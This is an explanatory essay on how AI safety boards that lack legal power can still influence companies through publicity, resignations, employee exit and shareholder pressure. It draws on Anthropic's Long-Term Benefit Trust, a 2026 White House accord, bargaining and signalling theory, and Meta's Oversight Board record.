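# How an AI safety board without legal power can influence a company: publicity, resignations, employee exit and shareholder pressure

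## What is an AI safety board, and what does it mean that it has no legal power?

An AI safety board is a group of people whom a company appoints to review, or advise on, the safety or ethics of the artificial intelligence (AI) it develops or sells. Companies also call these groups ethics boards, advisory councils or panels. Some draw their members from universities, medicine or public life, while others consist of the company's own staff. Medical research has long had similar groups, called ethics committees, which examine proposed studies on human subjects before they begin and can usually stop a study by refusing approval. Most AI safety boards have no power to stop anything, so a company can release a product even if the board's members say it is dangerous.

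A safety board without legal power may still influence the company, because ignoring it can lead to bad publicity, the loss of valued staff or impatient investors. How much influence it has depends on how those pressures work.

### Where a safety board stands in a company

Broadly, shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive runs it day to day with other senior executives. Shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. The directors set the company's priorities, oversee its risks and can replace the chief executive. The law requires them to act in the company's best interest (their "fiduciary duties"). The chief executive can dismiss almost anyone lower in the company. In business news, "the board" nearly always means the board of directors.

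A safety board has no set place in this line of authority. An executive or the directors set it up, and they can usually close it. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) work through the choices a company faces in creating one, from selecting members to funding. They use the term "ethics board" loosely, for a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They see advising the board of directors as one of its main jobs, because many directors work only part-time, rely on management for information and could use an independent ally inside or near the company. But the advice does little good if the directors lack the expertise to act on it or care mainly about profit, and a safety board can seldom make them follow it.

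### What makes a decision enforceable

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier call a safety board's decision enforceable when the company has a legal obligation to follow it and the board can take legal action to make the company do so. In their April 2023 preprint they asked whether a board's decisions should be "binding", but they changed the word to "enforceable" in the published version. "Enforceable" is the better word because a company can bind itself to do something that nobody can force it to do.

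Suppose a developer signs a contract with an outside safety board, promising not to release any model the board rejects. If the developer releases a rejected model anyway, the board can sue for breach of contract. But a court would usually order the developer only to pay compensation, and the model would stay on the market. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues conclude that a contract does not normally let a board force a company to follow its decisions.

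The compensation might be small, because the board itself loses hardly any money when the company overrides it, and the people whom an unsafe model could harm are not parties to the contract. The contract could name a penalty in advance, and a big enough penalty would make the company hesitate, but courts in many countries are reluctant to enforce penalties far larger than the loss. Courts do sometimes order a party to keep its promise rather than pay compensation, but a safety board would be unwise to count on this.

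Rights under company law don't depend on management keeping a promise. A company can create a special class of shares whose holder elects, say, two of the directors. The people the holder elects become directors, and if executives refused to recognise them, a court could settle who the lawful directors were. The same goes for rights written into the company's charter, the founding document that sets out how power is divided within it. Schuett and colleagues regard both kinds of right as typically enforceable. They knew of one AI company, Anthropic, that had used shares in this way, and of none that had amended its charter to give an ethics board rights.

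Examples are scarce because a company that gives a safety board enforceable rights gives up some control. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse for that reason. A committee of employees has an even weaker legal position because it is part of the company, and a company generally cannot sue itself.

### From advice to votes

Existing bodies differ greatly in how much power they hold, and the weakest only advise. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, introduced an advisory council in October 2025, with members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. In its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI asks the members to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but keeps responsibility for the decisions. Such advice can still shape a product. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted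 some of its future members on which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal committee that recommends whether the company should develop or deploy a model, and on what conditions. A companion AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from possible future systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) Insiders hear about plans earlier than outsiders and understand them better, so a committee like this may well have more influence than an outside council, but it has no more legal power. Management can remove its members or close the committee, much as Twitter did in 2022 when it dismissed several members of its ethical AI team and in effect closed it.

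A contract can give a board somewhat more legal power, as with Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the most legal power of these bodies.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. It is incorporated in Delaware, where the directors of such companies must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not determine who chooses the directors, and the Trust was created to address that.

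Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. After an early funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust may hold. The shares earn nothing, but they carry the right to elect and remove directors, which Anthropic phased in. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three, as time passed and the company reached certain milestones.

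In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of its board with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust could elect four of the seven directors when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

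This is full legal power, though the trustees' control over management is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, based on the company's prospectus, that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it. Those directors owe their duties to the company, not the Trust, so they might reach a different decision on the same facts.

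Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold strong rights. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, they jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not much like one for AI safety.

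The list of trustees gives that second remark some support. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that they include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, as the newest member, the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Their standing may help in a confrontation with a chief executive, but none of the three made his name in AI safety. Another trustee, Tino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and left later that year to work for Anthropic, the company announced, which casts a little doubt on the body's independence.

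Much less is public about how the trustees use their position. In the Trust's first years, Anthropic described the arrangement but did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders had to guess at fairly basic points, such as whether trustees have a positive duty to see that the company makes a profit. The prospectus has since made the voting rights much clearer. But the trustees also privately advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk, and outsiders cannot tell how often they have objected to a plan or what happened when they did.

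### The White House accord

In autumn 2026 a different kind of board entered the discussion. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

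- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the chance that a model breaks into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator tests the same thing from outside.
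- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems in them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they carry no penalties, and no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance. The signatories also did not settle who counts as an independent auditor, whether anyone will publish the audits, or what the committee of directors must do when an auditor finds something serious.

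The commitments also had no dates for two months, until officials and the companies agreed some on 3 December 2026. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. None of these deadlines had arrived in the first week of December, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

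Unfortunately, the weakest wording applies to the committee of directors, the only one of the four layers whose members hold legal power over the company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January.

Such a committee differs from a safety board because its members are directors, though both meet to discuss safety. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee of this type, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If two directors conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, they can take the matter to their colleagues, and a majority of the directors can instruct the chief executive or replace him. An advisory council that reaches the same conclusion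 can write to him but cannot instruct or replace him. Nothing in the accord obliges the directors to use their power, and they may never do so.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the three companies were also planning an independent Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set practical benchmarks for their public safety commitments. The authority would be outside all three companies, so it would be neither a safety board nor a committee of directors.

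### What remains when a board cannot go to court

Most safety boards, then, own no shares in the company, hold no seats on its board of directors and have at best a contract with it. Schuett and colleagues think these boards can still have influence through four levers, which are non-legal ways to make a company worse off if it ignores its safety board.

The board can publish its decisions, which may set off a public outcry. Members can resign and bring the company bad press, as members of boards at Google and at Axon, a maker of police equipment, have done. Employees can leave, or sign an open letter threatening to, which is serious for a company that struggles to find people with their skills. Activist shareholders can use their votes, proposals at annual meetings and access to the press to push management to change.

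The preprint puts "threaten to" in brackets before both "resign" and "leave", so it covers both threatening and acting. A board member who resigns can no longer object to later decisions from the board. A member who threatens to resign keeps their seat, but the threat works only if the company believes it. Schuett and colleagues do not discuss this tradeoff. They cover all four levers in a single paragraph and, apart from the remark about scarce talent, do not discuss when any of them would change a company's decisions.

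## Why would a company follow advice it is free to ignore?

A company sets up a safety board partly because it expects the board to earn it trust. Customers, regulators and prospective employees can't inspect an AI model themselves, and the company's own assurances mean little to them because every company makes similar ones. If a respected doctor or a former judge agrees to sit on the board, some of people's confidence in that person carries over to the company.

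A company also gains early warning. Outsiders with the right background can notice a problem that the product team has missed and raise it while it is still easy to fix. For example, a psychiatrist may see at once that a chatbot's tendency to agree with everything will be bad for a delusional user. The company would much rather learn this from her than from a later lawsuit.

Members can threaten to take these benefits away, but they can only take back the trust they brought. If few people knew the board existed, or nobody chose the product because of it, their departure will hardly reduce trust in the company. Departing members may also reveal something damaging, which can leave the company worse off than if it had never had a board. But the damage then comes from the information, which an employee or a journalist could also have revealed.

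### A simple model of compliance

Suppose a safety board recommends that a company delay a product, and the company would rather not. Let C be the cost of complying, in lost sales, extra engineering and ground lost to competitors. Let L be what the company would lose if board members publicly broke with it by resigning or publishing their objections. Let q be the company's estimate of the probability that they would do so if it ignored the recommendation.

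Following the board's advice costs the company C for certain. Ignoring it costs L with probability q and nothing otherwise, or qL on average. A company that weighs only money therefore follows the advice when qL > C, or q > C/L.

In a hypothetical case, a company's safety board wants it to hold back a chatbot for teenagers until the safeguards are better. The delay would cost $40 million, and a public break with the board would cost $200 million. The company complies if it thinks the chance of a break is above 20% (40/200), so a one-in-four chance is enough, even though that means the members probably won't act.

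Suppose the company could appoint a new board within weeks and so win back half of the lost trust. L then falls to $100 million, and q must exceed 0.4 for the company to follow the advice. If q is still one in four, the company now releases the chatbot, even though the advice, the product and the members' resolve have not changed.

Finally, if L is again $200 million but the delay would cost $300 million, perhaps because a competitor is about to release something similar, q would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. Even if the company were certain that every member would resign publicly, it would lose less by letting them resign than by delaying.

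A company may also try to regain trust without appointing anyone. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, classified 21,932 press releases from the years before and after firms' major violations of environmental, labour and consumer safety laws. Firms took more steps to build their reputation once their misconduct was public, but those steps typically did nothing for the people affected by the violation. A company that has fallen out with its safety board could likewise fund a university institute without changing its product. Firms evidently think such gestures are worth paying for, whether or not they win back trust.

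A company can also follow advice in part. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats leaving an organisation as a costly decision that its leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Leaders who think this way will concede only what it takes to keep people from leaving. In the example, suppose the company puts q at 0.5, and that a $10 million package of warnings and parental controls would satisfy enough members to lower q to 0.1. The package then costs $30 million on average ($10 million plus a tenth of $200 million), against $40 million for full compliance and $100 million for defiance. The company therefore chooses the package and follows the board's advice only in part.

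### Why complaints depend on the option to leave

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what unhappy members of an organisation can do. They can leave (exit) or complain in order to change things from within (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people more willing to complain than to leave. An important member's complaints have more force because she can leave, but once she has left there is one fewer person complaining.

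In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned this idea into a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something from her, for instance through a new tax. She can leave, put up with the loss, or complain, which is itself a burden to her. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, in which case she decides whether to leave or stay. Working backwards from that last decision, they found that the government gives way only if she would be better off leaving than staying on its terms and the government values keeping her more than what it took.

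This is nearly the model above, with a citizen in place of the board member and a government in place of the company. What the government took corresponds to C, and what it loses if the citizen leaves corresponds to L. The main difference is that q can only be 0 or 1, because each side knows exactly what the other wants. Hirschman reported a widespread belief that exit is uniquely powerful, but Clark and colleagues point out that it has no power over a government that can do without the citizen.

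In the game, a citizen who can foresee that the government will ignore her doesn't complain. Real board members do complain and get ignored. Either one side has misjudged the other, or the members get something out of complaining even when it fails. Hirschman came to accept the second possibility. He had at first considered only the time, effort and sometimes money that voice requires, but the protests after the US invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people can value taking part for its own sake.

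The game also shows that an observer can learn little from silence. A government that hears no complaints may depend heavily on its citizens and still ignore them, because they have nowhere to go. In the same way, if a safety board has never clashed with its company, the company may be following its advice, or the board's members may be unwilling to leave.

### What members give up by acting

To estimate q, the company has to consider what members would gain and lose by resigning. A member who resigns loses access to executives and unreleased products, perhaps a fee, and the chance to influence the next decision, which may matter more than this one. But she can warn the public, protect her reputation and keep a clear conscience. She will resign only if these matter more to her than what she would lose.

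The more a company listens to its board on small matters, the more influence members give up by resigning over a large one. A company that accepts nine minor recommendations may therefore be much freer to reject a tenth, major one. Members it has ignored for years lose little by resigning, so the company has reason to believe them when they threaten to, but by then the public may have stopped paying attention to the board.

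In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) uses a definition under which a party has bargaining power if it can make disagreement harmful to its opponent and can withstand the harm to itself. A board member who is a tenured professor with many other invitations can withstand that harm more easily than one for whom the board seat is the high point of a career.

A member can resign only once, and the members who care most about safety are likely to go first, which leaves a board that challenges the company less.

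A single resignation is often not enough to change a company's decision anyway. The company can blame one departure on temperament or a busy schedule, but it will struggle to explain eight that way. In the invented example, one resignation might cost the company $20 million, while the resignation of the whole board would cost $200 million. The company would therefore have no financial reason to accept a $40 million delay to keep one member, even if she were certain to resign otherwise.

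Board members rarely all resign without coordinating, though. If each of five members has a 0.2 chance of resigning and they decide independently, the chance that all five leave is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. An agreement to leave together raises that chance. It also makes leaving less of a sacrifice, because a seat on a board that everyone else has left is worth little. The company's obvious response is to win over one or two members first.

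### Credible threats

A threat is credible if the company expects that, when the time comes, the members would rather carry it out than back down. Schelling (1980), in an essay on bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), explains why credible threats are hard to make. A threat is meant to prevent something. Once that thing has happened, carrying out the threat can't prevent it and still hurts the person who made the threat. If the company releases the chatbot anyway, the members' resignation won't undo the release, and they may persuade themselves that they can do more good by staying. The company can foresee this, so it discounts the threat from the start.

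The members therefore have to make sure in advance that backing down would hurt them more than carrying out a threat. One way is to stake their reputation. A board that has told the newspapers it will resign over a product looks foolish if it stays. Schelling notes that outsiders must know both the original position and how the matter ended. If the company can keep either secret, the members can back down without damaging their reputation, and the company knows it. A confidentiality clause thus weakens a board's threats as well as stopping its announcements.

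Some people have more reputation to stake than others. Schelling's example is a car insurer, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because it has to protect its reputation for future accidents. An ethicist who advises several companies is in a similar position, because if she gives in at one, the others may hear about it.

But publicity also makes it harder for the company to give in. Schelling advises negotiators to help an opponent find an excuse for conceding, so it doesn't look like a surrender. An executive who would have quietly accepted a $40 million delay may refuse it if the press will call it a defeat. The embarrassment in effect adds to C. So a board may do better to object in private first and go public only if that fails.

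The wording of a threat matters too. Schelling recommends tying a threat to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, and leaving as little as possible to judgement. If board members say "We will resign if the company acts irresponsibly", both sides would be glad to conclude after the release that the company had not been irresponsible. "We will resign if the company releases the model before outside testers publish their results" leaves almost no room for argument.

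In principle no threat is too large, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But a company won't believe that its whole board will resign over the wording of a pop-up. Schelling's solution is to divide a large threat into a series of small ones. A country may doubt that a donor would ever end its foreign aid, but it will believe that the donor will make a small cut for each small misuse of funds, especially after the first cut. A safety board could publish a dissent, then refuse to endorse the next launch, and only then resign. Each step raises the company's estimate of q for the next one. A threat that members repeat but never carry out loses its force, because the company learns each time that it can defy the board without consequence.

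A company can also make resignations less likely by moving in small steps. If it releases a product to a few testers, then in one country and then everywhere, each step may seem too small to resign over.

A board does not need to be able to hurt the company more than it hurts itself. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence*, a set of lecture notes on national security, rejects the common argument that a threat is credible only if it would do more harm to the opponent than to the person making it. Each board member compares acting with not acting, and the company compares qL with C, so neither has to consider who would suffer more.

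### Costly signals

The company needs to know which board members mean what they say, and so do the journalists and customers whose reaction determines L. They can't tell from words alone, because anyone can claim to find a product alarming.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed the same difficulty in hiring, where employers can't directly see how productive an applicant will be. He argued that education helps them tell only if it costs productive people less. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1, and any given amount of education costs the productive ones half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with an amount of education that would cost a less productive worker 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so only the productive workers, who spend 0.75 for the same gain, get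 the education. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even though the education made nobody more productive.

Spence's theory fits resignations because it counts psychological costs as well as money. Suppose two board members have equivalent seats and the same fee, but only one believes the product will hurt people. On balance, she gives up less by leaving, because staying would trouble her conscience. Her resignation is a costly signal, meaning that people believe it because someone without her conviction would not have given up the seat. The public therefore learns more when a member gives up a well-paid, prestigious seat than when she gives up an unpaid one with two meetings a year, and it learns rather little if she resigns with a book contract.

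Spence was writing about people who send signals too rarely to build a reputation for reliability. What they give up to send a signal makes it credible instead. A safety board that publishes opinions every month can build a reputation for meaning what it says, much as Schelling's insurer does. A member who resigns for the first time has no such reputation, so what she gives up has to convince people.

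The same reasoning applies to the company when it appoints a board. A reckless company can appoint a powerless board about as easily as a careful one can, so the appointment alone should not convince anyone that the company is careful. If the public understands this, the board brings the company little trust, and L is small. A company that wants real credit for its safety board has to accept terms that a reckless company would find hard to accept, such as letting the members publish whatever they like.

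### Where the model falls short

Executives consider more than money. Some would hold back a dangerous product without any threat, while others would release it over everyone's objections because they believe it will do great good or that a less careful competitor will otherwise release one first. Even purely selfish executives have different interests from the company's. One whose bonus depends on the launch, or who plans to leave next year, may disregard a loss that would matter a great deal to shareholders.

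Advice can also work because it is convincing. Suppose the board shows that the chatbot, as designed, would lead to $60 million in lawsuits that nobody at the company had expected. The delay still costs $40 million but saves $60 million, so C is minus $20 million. The company complies even if it is sure that no board member will resign.

Drawing on research about expert communities, Belfield writes that experts tend to persuade decision-makers when, among other conditions, the issue is prominent but uncertain and the experts have access and credibility, agree with one another, and get involved early. Threats from the board can undermine some of these conditions. An executive who expects an ultimatum may stop showing the board early plans, and its members then hear about products too late to persuade anyone.

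I think the most serious gap for a board relying on this arithmetic is that qL > C omits harm to the public, and no estimate of q can correct that omission.

Even if the chatbot would do $1 billion of damage to its users, the inequality stays the same unless lawsuits, regulators or lost customers make the company bear some of that damage.

Concern for its reputation may not do much to make a company follow advice. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that had broken environmental rules. Their shares lost significant value, but only about as much as the legal penalties, so investors seem to have expected little further loss from the damage to the companies' reputations. For accounting fraud, however, the reputational loss far exceeds the legal penalties, presumably because the victims are investors, who can take their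 money elsewhere.

If AI follows the same pattern, a safety board will have more influence over harm to a company's own customers than over harm to strangers. But many of the worst risks fall on strangers, as when a model helps someone make a pathogen. The most capable models may also be the most profitable, so C is likely to be high in these same cases.

### Four questions to ask of any lever

Whether a lever can change a particular decision depends largely on four things:

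- Who bears the cost? A scandal that hurts users, or the member who resigns, adds nothing to L unless it also hurts the company. It works best when the executives making the decision feel it themselves.
- Can the company replace what it loses? It can often find new advisers within months. A team of researchers with rare skills may take years to rebuild.
- Will the people making the threat carry it out? The best evidence is what they would give up, what they did last time, and whether they have said publicly what would make them act.
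- Does the pressure come before the decision is irreversible? A company can withdraw a chatbot feature after an outcry, but it can't recall a model that anyone has been free to download. Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to act before anyone could make it, and a company does this when it launches a product first and consults its safety board afterwards. By then the members can only hope to influence the next decision.

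## What happens when a board makes its advice public?

When a safety board publishes its advice, it informs people who can punish the company, which the board can't do itself. Customers may leave, a regulator may open an inquiry, and a court may eventually award damages. The company loses nothing until one of them acts, and much can go wrong before then.

Publishing advice influences a company only if a journalist notices it, readers care enough to act, and the company believes that following the advice would calm them. A journalist is likely to notice if the board is famous, and unlikely to if the advice is a forty-page document on the company's own website. If the company expects its critics to be just as angry after it complies, publicity gives it little reason to do so.

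In the previous section's model, q was the company's estimate of the chance that board members would break with it in public. If a board publishes all its advice, q is 1, and the company is instead uncertain about L, the loss that follows. In the invented chatbot example, delaying the release would cost $40 million. Suppose the company estimates a 50% chance that major newspapers will report the board's objection and, if they do, a 30% chance that parents and regulators will react strongly enough to cost it $200 million. The expected loss from releasing the chatbot is $30 million (0.5 × 0.3 × 200), less than the cost of delay, so the company releases it. If the chance of a strong reaction were 50%, the expected loss would be $50 million and the company would wait.

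A board's public advice can help people win damages from the company even if no newspaper reports it. If the company's chatbot harms a child, the family's lawyers will look for evidence that the company knew of the danger, and a dated public warning from its own advisers is some of the best evidence they could find. A private memo could also be evidence, but the lawyers would have to learn that it exists and obtain it.

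Advice sometimes becomes public without the board's consent, as in the leak about ChatGPT's adult mode, but a board can hardly plan on that.

### Recommendations that are hard to evade

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has followed a board's public advice when the advice asks for a specific action by a set date. Suppose a board asks the company to publish, by 1 March, how often its chatbot gave out a crisis line in simulated conversations with suicidal users. On 2 March anyone can check for the figure, and if it is missing, a reporter can write a second story without any expertise. If the board writes only that it is worried about the chatbot's effect on teenagers, the company can end the matter by replying that it shares the worry and takes safety very seriously.

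In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board asked the company, then still called Facebook, for a report on how it had enforced its rules in general during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company answered that it would keep looking for ways to communicate how well it was fighting COVID-19 misinformation, a different and easier subject. *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 account by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues of how the board tracks its recommendations, blames both Meta and the board's drafting. The recommendation had combined several requests without defining success, and the two sides had communicated only in writing.

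The board now asks for one change per recommendation and says how it will judge whether the change has been made. In a 2025 case about manipulated media, for example, it asked Meta to show its warning labels in each user's own language, and said it would consider this done once Meta published a list of the languages in which the labels were available.

But making specific requests can tempt a board that wants a good record to ask for new wording, because changes to published text are the easiest to verify. Shiffman and colleagues report that, as of December 2023, 51% of the board's recommendations that Meta had verifiably carried out, fully or partly, concerned the wording of its content rules. Only 29% concerned enforcement, meaning how Meta's moderators and software apply the rules to posts. Among recommendations still in progress, 28% concerned wording and 47% concerned enforcement. Enforcement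 changes take longer to build, and only Meta's internal data can prove that they were made.

### Rulings and recommendations at Meta

The Oversight Board is by far the best-measured case of public advice to a technology company. Meta created it after a series of scandals in 2018, and it has published decisions since January 2021. Most of its work concerns posts on Facebook and Instagram, and only some concerns AI, but its procedures would suit an AI safety board reasonably well.

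Meta's Oversight Board has two kinds of power. It can rule that a particular post must stay up or come down, and Meta has promised to obey these rulings. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta is free to reject these recommendations, but either way it has a duty to respond publicly to each one within 60 days.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. The board also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and board member, recalls in the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have expelled Facebook from the country. Meta followed the order to remove the video but refused the recommendation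 to suspend his accounts.

Yoshino says Meta has never disobeyed a ruling of this kind. But Douek (2024) points out in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that even these rulings have force only for as long as Meta agrees that they do.

Yoshino now thinks the board's recommendations have had a greater effect than its rulings. He had expected the opposite, and when he interviewed for the job he kept asking whether the board's decisions were binding. Many of the rulings corrected blunders that Meta would not have defended anyway, while a recommendation can address the cause of a blunder.

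### What the 75 percent counts

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them, in whole or in part, by the board's own count.

The Oversight Board's published figures don't support the claim that Meta adopted about three-quarters of the board's recommendations, at least on an ordinary reading of "adopted". The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a nearly identical figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, but counts those that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it was already doing. The table compares the report's detailed counts with the earlier ones from Shiffman and colleagues.

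| Status of the recommendation | December 2023 (of 242) | August 2025 (of 317) |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows Meta did it in full | 17% | 19% (60) |
| Published evidence shows Meta did it in part | 10% | 15% (47) |
| Meta reports progress | 33% | 28% (89) |
| Meta says it has done it, or already did, without published proof | 19% | 15% (47) |
| Meta declined, ignored or reframed it | 20% | 23% (72) |

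The first four rows for August 2025 add up to 77%, slightly more than the headline figure. Only the first two, which total 34%, are based on published evidence that Meta acted. The 75% that Yoshino and Lemos cite must also include promises and unproven claims, unless that 34% share more than doubled in the following eleven months.

Roughly the same figure has been in use for four years, but it has referred to different things. Meta's *Q3/2022 Key Highlights* (2022) gave 75% as the share of recommendations that the company had committed to carry out or was assessing for feasibility.

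There was some real improvement in the proven share, which rose from 27% to 34% in twenty months, or from 41% to 47% excluding recommendations that are still open. The broad total used in the headline fell from 79% to 77% over the same period, so it did not reflect this improvement.

The board and Meta also define "in part" differently. The board uses it when Meta has carried out a central component of a recommendation and supplied data to prove it, even if Meta may have missed something important. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company's public list of its answers, uses "implementing in part" when Meta agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, work related to the board's guidance. A company could meet Meta's definition without doing any of what the board asked for.

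Nobody outside Meta and the board appears to have published a full count. The board's count is stricter than Meta's because it requires proof, but the board chooses the categories and much of the proof has to come from Meta. Meta has demonstrably acted on about a third of the advice and has openly turned down or sidestepped nearly a quarter, and the rest is unfinished or unproven.

### What Meta refused and what it left open

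On 8 May 2026 Meta answered seven recommendations, most of them about AI-generated content, and accepted none in full. It refused to write separate rules for AI-generated material, which the board wanted so that labelling and disclosure would no longer fall under the misinformation rules. It agreed in part to three others, including one on showing users where an image came from. It said it was assessing whether two more were feasible and was already doing the seventh.

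A company can also delay for a long time by saying that it is "assessing feasibility", which leaves its position less clear than a refusal would. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, including by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill. Its Oversight Board responded that April with 17 recommendations, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported. One asked Meta to assess how the changes might harm LGBT people and report on this every six months. Another asked it to delete the word "transgenderism" from its policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of both and still listed both that way a year later, although deleting one word seems to need little assessment.

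Meta has kept its promise to reply. By the end of 2025, it had answered 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta has 60 days to answer a recommendation but no deadline for carrying it out. Shiffman and colleagues found that 53% of Meta's first replies earned only a middling grade for completeness because they contained no timetable. In January 2021, the board first asked Meta to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram, and the company did so in 2024 or early 2025.

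The duty to respond does help the board keep pressing an issue. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop and publish measures of how well it protects elections. In October 2026, days before another Brazilian vote, the board complained that Meta still published only measures of activity, such as the number of accounts it had removed (Oversight Board, 2026). Newspapers reported the complaint at once because Meta had just disabled some of President Lula's campaign advertisements by mistake. The complaint would have been much weaker without the earlier request on record.

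In the same week, Brazil's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). The order came a day before the board's statement, so the statement didn't prompt it. The board, by contrast, had been waiting for its figures for years.

Meta sometimes follows the cautious part of the board's advice but not the rest. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) acknowledged that Meta was following its advice to test carefully before expanding. But the board had not yet received the first report it had asked for, on Meta's criteria for judging whether a country was too risky. It also urged Meta not to replace professional fact-checking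 with the notes. A day earlier, Meta had said it hoped the notes would become a replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*.

### Is the board's influence real?

Some changes at Meta are easy to trace to the board. After it criticised Meta's handling of an altered video of President Biden, the company began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users saw 360 million labelled items on Facebook and clicked for more information on 6 million of them, or under 2%. The labels may also inform people who never click, but these figures don't measure that.

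The board has also tried to measure effects on users. Meta used to remove most posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous, but it followed the board's advice to relax the ban. The board's analysts then found that the daily number of posts using the word rose 19.5%, counting only posts with more than 50,000 views. This suggests Meta may have been suppressing legitimate speech. However, the analysts had no control group. They compared a period in 2024 with a later one that ran into 2025, and the news from the Middle East changed a great deal between the two.

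Douek grants that the board is meaningfully independent and that it won reforms activists had sought for years. One of her main complaints is that it tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations, which is easier than finding out whether they improve anyone's life. She also argues that it avoids the hardest questions, which are the ones Meta created it to answer. If she is right, a high adoption rate is partly a sign of timid advice, because a board can raise its rate by asking for less.

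Ben Wyskida of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a rival group of critics, was harsher. After the January 2025 overhaul, he told Fast Company that the members had been "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" and should resign together (*What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?*, 2025).

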